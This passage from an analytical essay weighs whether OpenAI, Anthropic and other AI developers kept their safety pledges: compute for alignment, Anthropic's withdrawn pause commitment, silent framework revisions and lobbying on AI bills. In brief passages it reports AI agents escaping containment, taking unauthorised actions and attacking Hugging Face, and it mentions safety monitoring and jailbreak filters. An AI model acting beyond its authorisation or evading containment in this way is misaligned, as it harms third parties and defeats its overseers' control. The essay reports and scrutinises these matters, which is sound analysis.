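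OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured, or whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received, and it did not name anyone to do the counting. Its announcement also described the recipient in two ways. The opening paragraph introduces the new team and dedicates the computing power "to this effort". A later passage dedicates it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute".

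Even the team did not know exactly what it had been promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total coming in the fourth year.

### What happened to the team

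Kahn's article appeared in *Fortune* on 21 May 2024, less than eleven months after the announcement. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between reviews. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

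All of these sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. Neither OpenAI nor the two executives responded to Kahn's questions. But Leike made part of the complaint under his own name, writing on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His post confirms a shortage, but not its size or who was responsible.

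The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and three other members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever said he regretted the vote, left the board and never returned to work, and the team lost the only leader with enough influence to win arguments over GPUs. If they are right, the pledge had depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI was neglecting the pledge even while its chief scientist was leading the team.

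One innocent explanation is that GPUs were scarce and OpenAI was refusing every team's requests. This is possible, since Kahn gives no figures for other teams. But reserving a fixed share for alignment is meant to keep the research from having to compete with products for chips.

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, until they reached a "breaking point". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they needed to keep raising their safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to control future ones. That may have been a sincere change of mind about what reduces risk.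 If so, OpenAI could have withdrawn the pledge and explained why, but it went on to say that it was keeping the pledge.

### How a fixed amount shrank

A promise of a fixed amount of computing power gets easier to keep as a company grows, and OpenAI grew quickly. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) puts the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Computing power rose even faster, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is roughly fourfold growth a year, and Epoch AI thought growth in 2026 would probably be similar.

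Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year of the pledge, and that this total quadrupled each year. A fifth of the original stock is 20 units. The table shows what share of its total the company would have given to alignment each year under each interpretation that Kahn's source described.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
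|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2024–25 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 2025–26 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.06% |
| 2026–27 | 6,400 | 0.31% | 0.08% | 0.27% |
| All four years | 8,500 | 0.94% | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Even if computing power only tripled each year, the share under the most generous interpretation would still fall from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth, and would come to 2% over the four years. The shares would be larger if "secured" included many chips that had not yet arrived.

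Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate in chips. Fourfold annual growth implies that OpenAI had about 50,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2023, and a fifth of that is 10,000. On the most generous interpretation, the pledge amounted to 10,000 H100-equivalents running for four years. All of OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 could have done that much work in about nine days.

So only the first year or two could have been much of a sacrifice. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" and says revenue tracks it, citing annual revenue of about $2 billion on 0.2 gigawatts in 2023. At that rate, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 would have supported roughly $200 million of revenue a year. Giving that up for alignment research would have been good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but according to Kahn's sources, the company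 declined to do so when it would have been the strongest evidence.

OpenAI may nevertheless have kept the literal promise by now, or may do so before the four years end in July 2027. If it used most of the promised computing power late in that period, it could meet the pledge's wording without making the sacrifice that impressed Alexander.

### OpenAI's later account of the promise

In July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Like the podcast host, they left out the pledge's words "to date". Only if the answer was no did they ask what percentage OpenAI was actually dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise "over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman then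 posted that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

This purpose was broader than the original one. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had said the new team's work would add to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safe. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include those existing efforts, so OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway towards the target.

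Altman has a point about who was to receive the computing power. The announcement said that many teams would contribute, so a shortage in the Superalignment team alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word. Knowing how much computing power the other teams used for aligning superintelligence would settle the question, but no figure is public. OpenAI could easily have made the pledge checkable by promising a set number of chip-hours each year and letting an auditor count them.

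### What outsiders can check in the later record

Outsiders usually find out when OpenAI closes a safety team or loses its safety staff. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* reports that OpenAI dissolved another group, its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. The same article, citing The Information, says that safety work now comes under the chief research officer, Mark Chen. That could make safety staff less independent, or it could bring them closer to the people who train the models. Outsiders can't tell which from headcounts and organisation charts, so they still depend largely on people who leave, such as David Robinson.

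OpenAI has strengthened its board's supervision, at least on paper. OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's posts. Altman was one of its four leaders, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. By September the company had replaced it with an independent committee, led by the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, that could delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. Outsiders don't know how often the committee has overruled an executive, although the rules are public.

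Paul Christiano joined that committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on testing AI models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, says he also joined its board and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

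A company that intended to ignore its safety committee would take a risk by appointing Christiano, because he could resign and explain why. His arrival is therefore better evidence than another statement of concern, but it is only modest evidence, because Sutskever also had a seat on the board, as well as a senior job in the company, and his team did not get its GPUs. Christiano wrote that his joining was not an endorsement and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

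In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, this one for the compute used to monitor its most capable models. It had expanded that monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running models, as opposed to training them) being monitored. OpenAI will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not say how much of its computing the monitoring covers. If it covers a tenth of the total, it uses 2% of the total, and if it covers half, it uses 10%.

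With the growth assumed in the table, even 2% would come to 128 units in 2026–27, more than the 80 units that the most generous interpretation of the old pledge required over all four years. But monitoring is not research into aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI has its own reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman also said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. He gave no number, so this is harder to check than his 2023 promise.

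OpenAI's accounts of misbehaviour by its agents are easiest to check when somebody outside the company saw it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the agents took more than 17,000 individual actions against Hugging Face in one weekend. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet, so its openness about it is weak evidence of how it treats incidents that nobody else notices. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted this in a letter of 9 September and gave OpenAI until 24 September to list every case in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

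Revealing an embarrassing incident that it could have hidden is better evidence of a company's candour than a statement of its values. But the number of incidents a company reveals is a poor measure of safety, because a company that looks harder or hides less will report more. Outside testing helps with this. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those numbers can't be used to rank the two companies unless the institute tested their models equally hard. They would be more useful for checking OpenAI's candour, provided the institute published each case and outsiders could see whether OpenAI had found and reported the same behaviour in its own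 tests.

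## Anthropic's promise to pause and how it was rewritten

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of stronger models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. It made this promise in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The promise could have cost Anthropic much more than OpenAI's pledge, eleven weeks earlier, to devote a fifth of its computing power to alignment would have cost OpenAI. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which it expected safeguards to be hardest to put in place.

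### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
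| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving unreliable information about biological weapons | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or has low-level autonomous abilities | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat, and no release until expert testers fail to extract dangerous help |
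| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised to define this before training an ASL-3 model | The same |

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage directly caused by a model. It promised to test for the next level's abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (roughly, its computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model was just below that point, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be only two thirds of the dangerous amount.

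If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a better test and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

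This commitment was unilateral. Anthropic said in a footnote that it would apply even if other companies' models were just as dangerous, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. After consulting governments, it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. When Anthropic announced the policy, it called the commitments "our current best guess" and said it hoped they would start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to have better safeguards.

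### The stricter protections of May 2025

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks related to weapons of mass destruction, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use such weapons, but it could not rule this out. By then, its policy required the stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was well short of the threshold.

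To meet the standard, Anthropic used other AI models to scan users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. It offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around this filter, and aimed to fix such weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions for legitimate research. To prevent theft of the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One required two people to approve any access to the weights, and another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that copying out a large model would take a long time.

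These measures used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, so they are some evidence that Anthropic would accept drawbacks for safety. They do not show that it would have paused, because it had started preparing after its previous launch and the safeguards were ready when it needed them. Anthropic later wrote that the safeguards had come at "reasonable costs".

Anthropic also narrowed the standard about a week before the launch. Until then, the only insiders ASL-3 security didn't have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the misuse it feared, many people using an unguarded model, was more likely to result from jailbreaking the model than from stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That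 argument is plausible, but a company about to miss its own standard would have wanted the same change, and outsiders can't tell which reason led Anthropic to make it.

### From version 1 to version 3

The first large revision came in October 2024. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, which it said the science of testing could not yet support. It also admitted several lapses under the old version, and Anthropic (2026) still lists them on its website. For example, its latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would probably not have discovered these lapses, so admitting them was good evidence of candour.

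Anthropic was less open about another change in the same revision. It dropped its promise to keep its finances ready for a pause, and in the changelog it mentioned only "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It acknowledged this in March 2025, saying that the promise would add unnecessary complexity. When Opus 4 came out, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. By then Anthropic had defined two thresholds for more dangerous abilities and tested Opus 4 against both, which fulfilled part of the promise's purpose. But it had not specified most of the safeguards a model beyond those thresholds would need, and it conceded in 2026 that its higher levels were still "largely undefined".

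Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still includes the central promise, and opens by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

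Anthropic kept some conditional promises to delay. The table compares them with the 2023 policy for cases where the company cannot make a strong argument that a new model is safe.

| Situation | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause | Delay until the model is safe or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's measures are at least as good |
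| At least one close rival has weak safety measures | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

Anthropic wrote that the last situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. So the new policy contains no promise to delay in the situation that worried Anthropic most. The other two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model would not count as highly capable if AI sped up research dramatically but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress steady.

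In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Later revisions strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic narrowed its promise about who would see the full risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

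The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its promises do not cover. Outsiders cannot check how strongly it considers pausing. A company can pause without having promised to, and later that year Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks.

### A correction or a retreat

Anthropic (2026) presents version 3 as a correction, writing that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that the US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and that some of the safeguards Anthropic had imagined for later levels might be impossible for one company. It cites a RAND report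 which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic publicly admitted the problem before reaching ASL-4, rather than keeping the promise in name only by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet. OpenAI handled its compute pledge less well, saying it was keeping the pledge while describing its purpose more broadly than before. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the idea later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. A promise can have benefits like these even if the company later withdraws it.

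Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got a different impression. The 2023 policy supports his argument less than he suggests, because its emergency clause applied when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, a much narrower condition than a competitor having weaker safeguards.

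Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* questioned whether such if-then commitments had ever implied that a company would pause alone. One replied that it would be "kinda weird" to read them as making an exception when other groups were not delaying. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describes the original as a commitment to pause, and the footnote about rivals' models supports that reading.

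Critics see the change as evidence that a developer keeps a promise only until doing so hurts its business. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes Anthropic as abandoning a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

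Competitors were already advancing quickly in 2023, which weakens that explanation. Anthropic was racing OpenAI and Google at the time, and it wrote its footnote about other companies' models with rivals in mind. The argument for version 3 is essentially "better us than them," and anyone who accepted it in 2023 would not have promised to pause alone. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have expected governments to step in before the promise became hard to keep. Its own account supports the second explanation, since it writes that it hoped to be coordinating with governments by the time it reached the higher levels.

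Both readings can be right, because one is mainly about sincerity and the other about prediction. Anthropic may have meant its promise in 2023 and been honest about withdrawing it, but an outsider who used the promise to predict what Anthropic would do at ASL-4 would have been misled, because the promise was no longer in force when it mattered. The withdrawal is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since both a worried company and an unworried one would drop a promise if they expected that keeping it would let a careless rival take the lead. The promise would have been stronger evidence if breaking it had carried a penalty, for instance if customers could cancel their contracts or an outside body had to approve any weakening.

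### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

An older dispute concerns a supposed commitment that Anthropic never published. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", in the words of the 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. On this understanding, Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research but release one only after a competitor had released something as good, to avoid pushing others to hurry.

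Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has collected evidence that others heard the same thing. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled discussing the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022 and leaving with the same impression. Branwen added that Anthropic's first two Claude models were consistent with it, since both were weaker than OpenAI's best. Samin also reports, citing unnamed sources, that another early investor, Nishad Singh, understood Amodei the same way. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its peers on most of the common tests.

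Evan Hubinger replied at the time that the strategy had been "more amorphous" than a rule against advancing the state of the art. As he understood it, Anthropic meant to think carefully about when to release models. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported asking Anthropic, which said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

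A mishearing is less likely when several people independently form the same impression. But no document records a promise, and Samin is unsure whether Branwen took Amodei's words as one. Amodei may have described a plan too firmly, or he may have made a commitment and later dropped it. Either way, Anthropic had a reason not to correct the impression, because it would have appealed to investors worried about a race. A private assurance like this is poor evidence for outsiders, who cannot read its terms or show that anyone broke it.

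Hubinger also said the strategy had since become more explicit. Anthropic would write commitments into its Responsible Scaling Policy that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, and would scale up only within them. Anthropic removed the policy's central commitment less than two years later.

### Changes that developers did not announce

Written commitments help outsiders only if those outsiders notice when the wording changes. In September 2026, Zhu published the first systematic measurement of how often they would notice. Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers, seven of which had published more than one. Zhu then followed 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and checked whether a reader could have learned what had changed from each company's own account of the revision.

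Suppose a company makes four changes that matter. It announces a new promise to publish risk reports and a switch from testing models every three months to every six. It also replaces "will pause" with "may pause" but announces only that it has updated its procedures. It deletes a promise to let outsiders test its models and never mentions the deletion. On Zhu's lenient standard, only the deletion counts as a silent change, so the rate of silent changes is 25%. On the strict standard, the vaguely announced change also counts, so the rate is 50%. The removal of Anthropic's promise to prepare its finances for a pause resembles the vaguely announced change.

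Where companies gave an account of their revisions, they left out 64% of the material changes by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one. The table adds up Zhu's counts for each company.

| Company | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 24% |
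| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Seventy-five percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. This figure excludes new commitments. If those count as improvements, about 48% of all changes were for the worse.

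Of the commitments each company changed, Anthropic and OpenAI weakened a larger share than xAI did, although they get far better safety grades. One likely reason is that firm commitments leave more room for weakening than commitments worded with "may" from the start.

Companies were also less likely to disclose weakenings than strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were left out of the company's account of its changes, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the difference went the same way in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account. Zhu does not conclude that anyone was hiding anything, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added. Either way, the framework looks stronger than it is to a reader who relies on the changelog.

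Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu found that the marked-up copy for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the changelog and the note on Anthropic's website left two of them unclear. But Anthropic published no marked-up copy for version 3.0, its largest revision. Of that version's 86 material changes, 58 were undisclosed by the strict standard and 27 by the lenient one. The company explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a list of the changes.

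xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so its rate of silent changes can't be calculated. A ranking by that rate would leave out xAI, the company that tells its readers the least.

These percentages are approximate for several reasons. A Claude model did the first round of coding, so an Anthropic product helped judge Anthropic's documents. Zhu checked the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was full or vague, which affects the strict figure much more than the lenient one. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments also lowers the strict figure from 64% to 49%.

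A more basic limit is that the study, like Stelling and colleagues' scores, measures what companies write, not what they do. Changes in wording are better evidence of what a company wants to be free to do later than of what it is doing now.

### Whether four companies moved the goalposts

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to stop development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

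The charge fits Anthropic, although its two conditional promises to delay remain. For the other three, Zhu's study allows a partial check.

OpenAI's revision fits the general pattern of retreat best. It weakened 30 commitments and strengthened two. One of the 30 was a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". The new version has only a clause on outside evaluation that OpenAI can use at its discretion, and its twelve-item changelog does not mention the change. Although the original commitment was not a promise to pause, it matters for pausing because outsiders with access could say whether a model had reached a threshold.

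Google DeepMind changed a threshold in its framework. An earlier version described a model that could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020–2024. The later version replaced that period with "historical rates" and dropped the number, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without a number or a fixed period, it is harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold. The company's next revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

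Meta fits the description least well. It strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones. The reviewers could still be right about Meta, because these counts weight every commitment equally, and weakening one promise to stop development could matter more than all 57 additions.

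## Companies' calls for regulation compared with their lobbying and legal duties

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on the grounds that careless rivals would carry on. A law that binds every developer would remove that problem, so a company that fears a race should want one and be willing to accept the burdens it imposes. A company that only wants to look worried can praise regulation in general while resisting each actual bill. It is fairly easy to compare lobbying letters with the bills they address, because the letters are dated and the bills have fixed texts.

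### Four companies and the same bills

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain capability level and be able to revoke those licences. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, a category that carries heavy duties. *TIME* published the paper in June 2023 as evidence that OpenAI was working to weaken the kind of rules it publicly called for. The final Act did not put such systems in that category. The contrast is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, because Altman wanted licences only for the most capable models, while the EU's category would also have covered much less capable ones.

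SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was much closer to what Altman had asked for. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and not release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of most penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. Wiener made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

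The next year California passed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and others already followed, so the endorsement required little of the company. OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California should accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead.

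New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul cut it back to roughly match SB 53 before signing it that December. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Anthropic's public record on the RAISE Act is more mixed. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, criticised the legislature's version as too broad, and both Anthropic and OpenAI praised the law after Hochul had weakened it.

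OpenAI's preference for federal rules does not excuse its opposition to SB 1047, because it did not then seek strong federal rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws and offered voluntary cooperation in return. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", which is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency he proposed in 2023. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were pressing for the ban, while Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times* as too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban.

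| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has warned of extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave guarded support | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Proposed accepting other regimes' rules instead | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Lobbied against, then called it a positive step |
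| RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed once weakened | Criticised, then welcomed once weakened | Did not endorse | Belongs to a trade group that opposed it |
| Federal override of state laws, 2025 | Asked for it | Opposed the ten-year ban | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |

Of the four companies, only Anthropic gave even guarded support to the state bills while legislators could still reject them. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all warned of extinction. If Anthropic counts as a supporter of binding rules and the other three do not, a leader's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, because the one supporter and two of the three non-supporters had leaders who gave such warnings. Four companies are far too few for a reliable estimate. Meta opposed nearly every proposal, which is consistent with what its leaders say about the danger.

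### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes Leading the Future as wanting light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Public First as wanting stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The main sums from AI companies, their executives and their investors were:

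| Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in OpenAI | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, the non-profit behind Public First | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| Meta | Its own super PACs, for state elections | $65 million set aside by February 2026 |

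The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a New York congressional primary in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

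OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act, but its president helped fund a campaign against one of the people who wrote it. The money was the Brockmans' own, so it does not prove what OpenAI wanted. Still, the donation is a better guide to how OpenAI would treat the next such bill than the company's welcome, which came after the fight over the bill had ended.

The Brockmans had originally promised $50 million (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). In the autumn, Brockman told staff he had no plans to pay the second half because the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits pressure from OpenAI staff for the reversal. If that is right, the reversal is better evidence about the employees than about Brockman.

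Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its two $20 million gifts to Public First Action can be used to influence the election of any candidate. This condition matters less than it seems to, because money that Anthropic earmarks for public education lets the group spend other donors' money on campaigns. Axios (2026) reports that the group is tied to three super PACs. The group said it had raised $80 million when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, so it had other donors (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

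The gifts are better evidence than a speech because they promote rules that would also bind Anthropic, but Anthropic could afford them. When it sold shares to the public that November, it raised $81.3 billion, about 2,000 times what it had given.

### The June 2026 proposal

Amodei's June essay asks for much more than SB 53. Amodei writes that Anthropic had favoured transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have added paperwork and missed the real risks. By 2026, in his view, the risks had arrived, and he cites the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws. He proposes treating the most powerful models as the US Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft:

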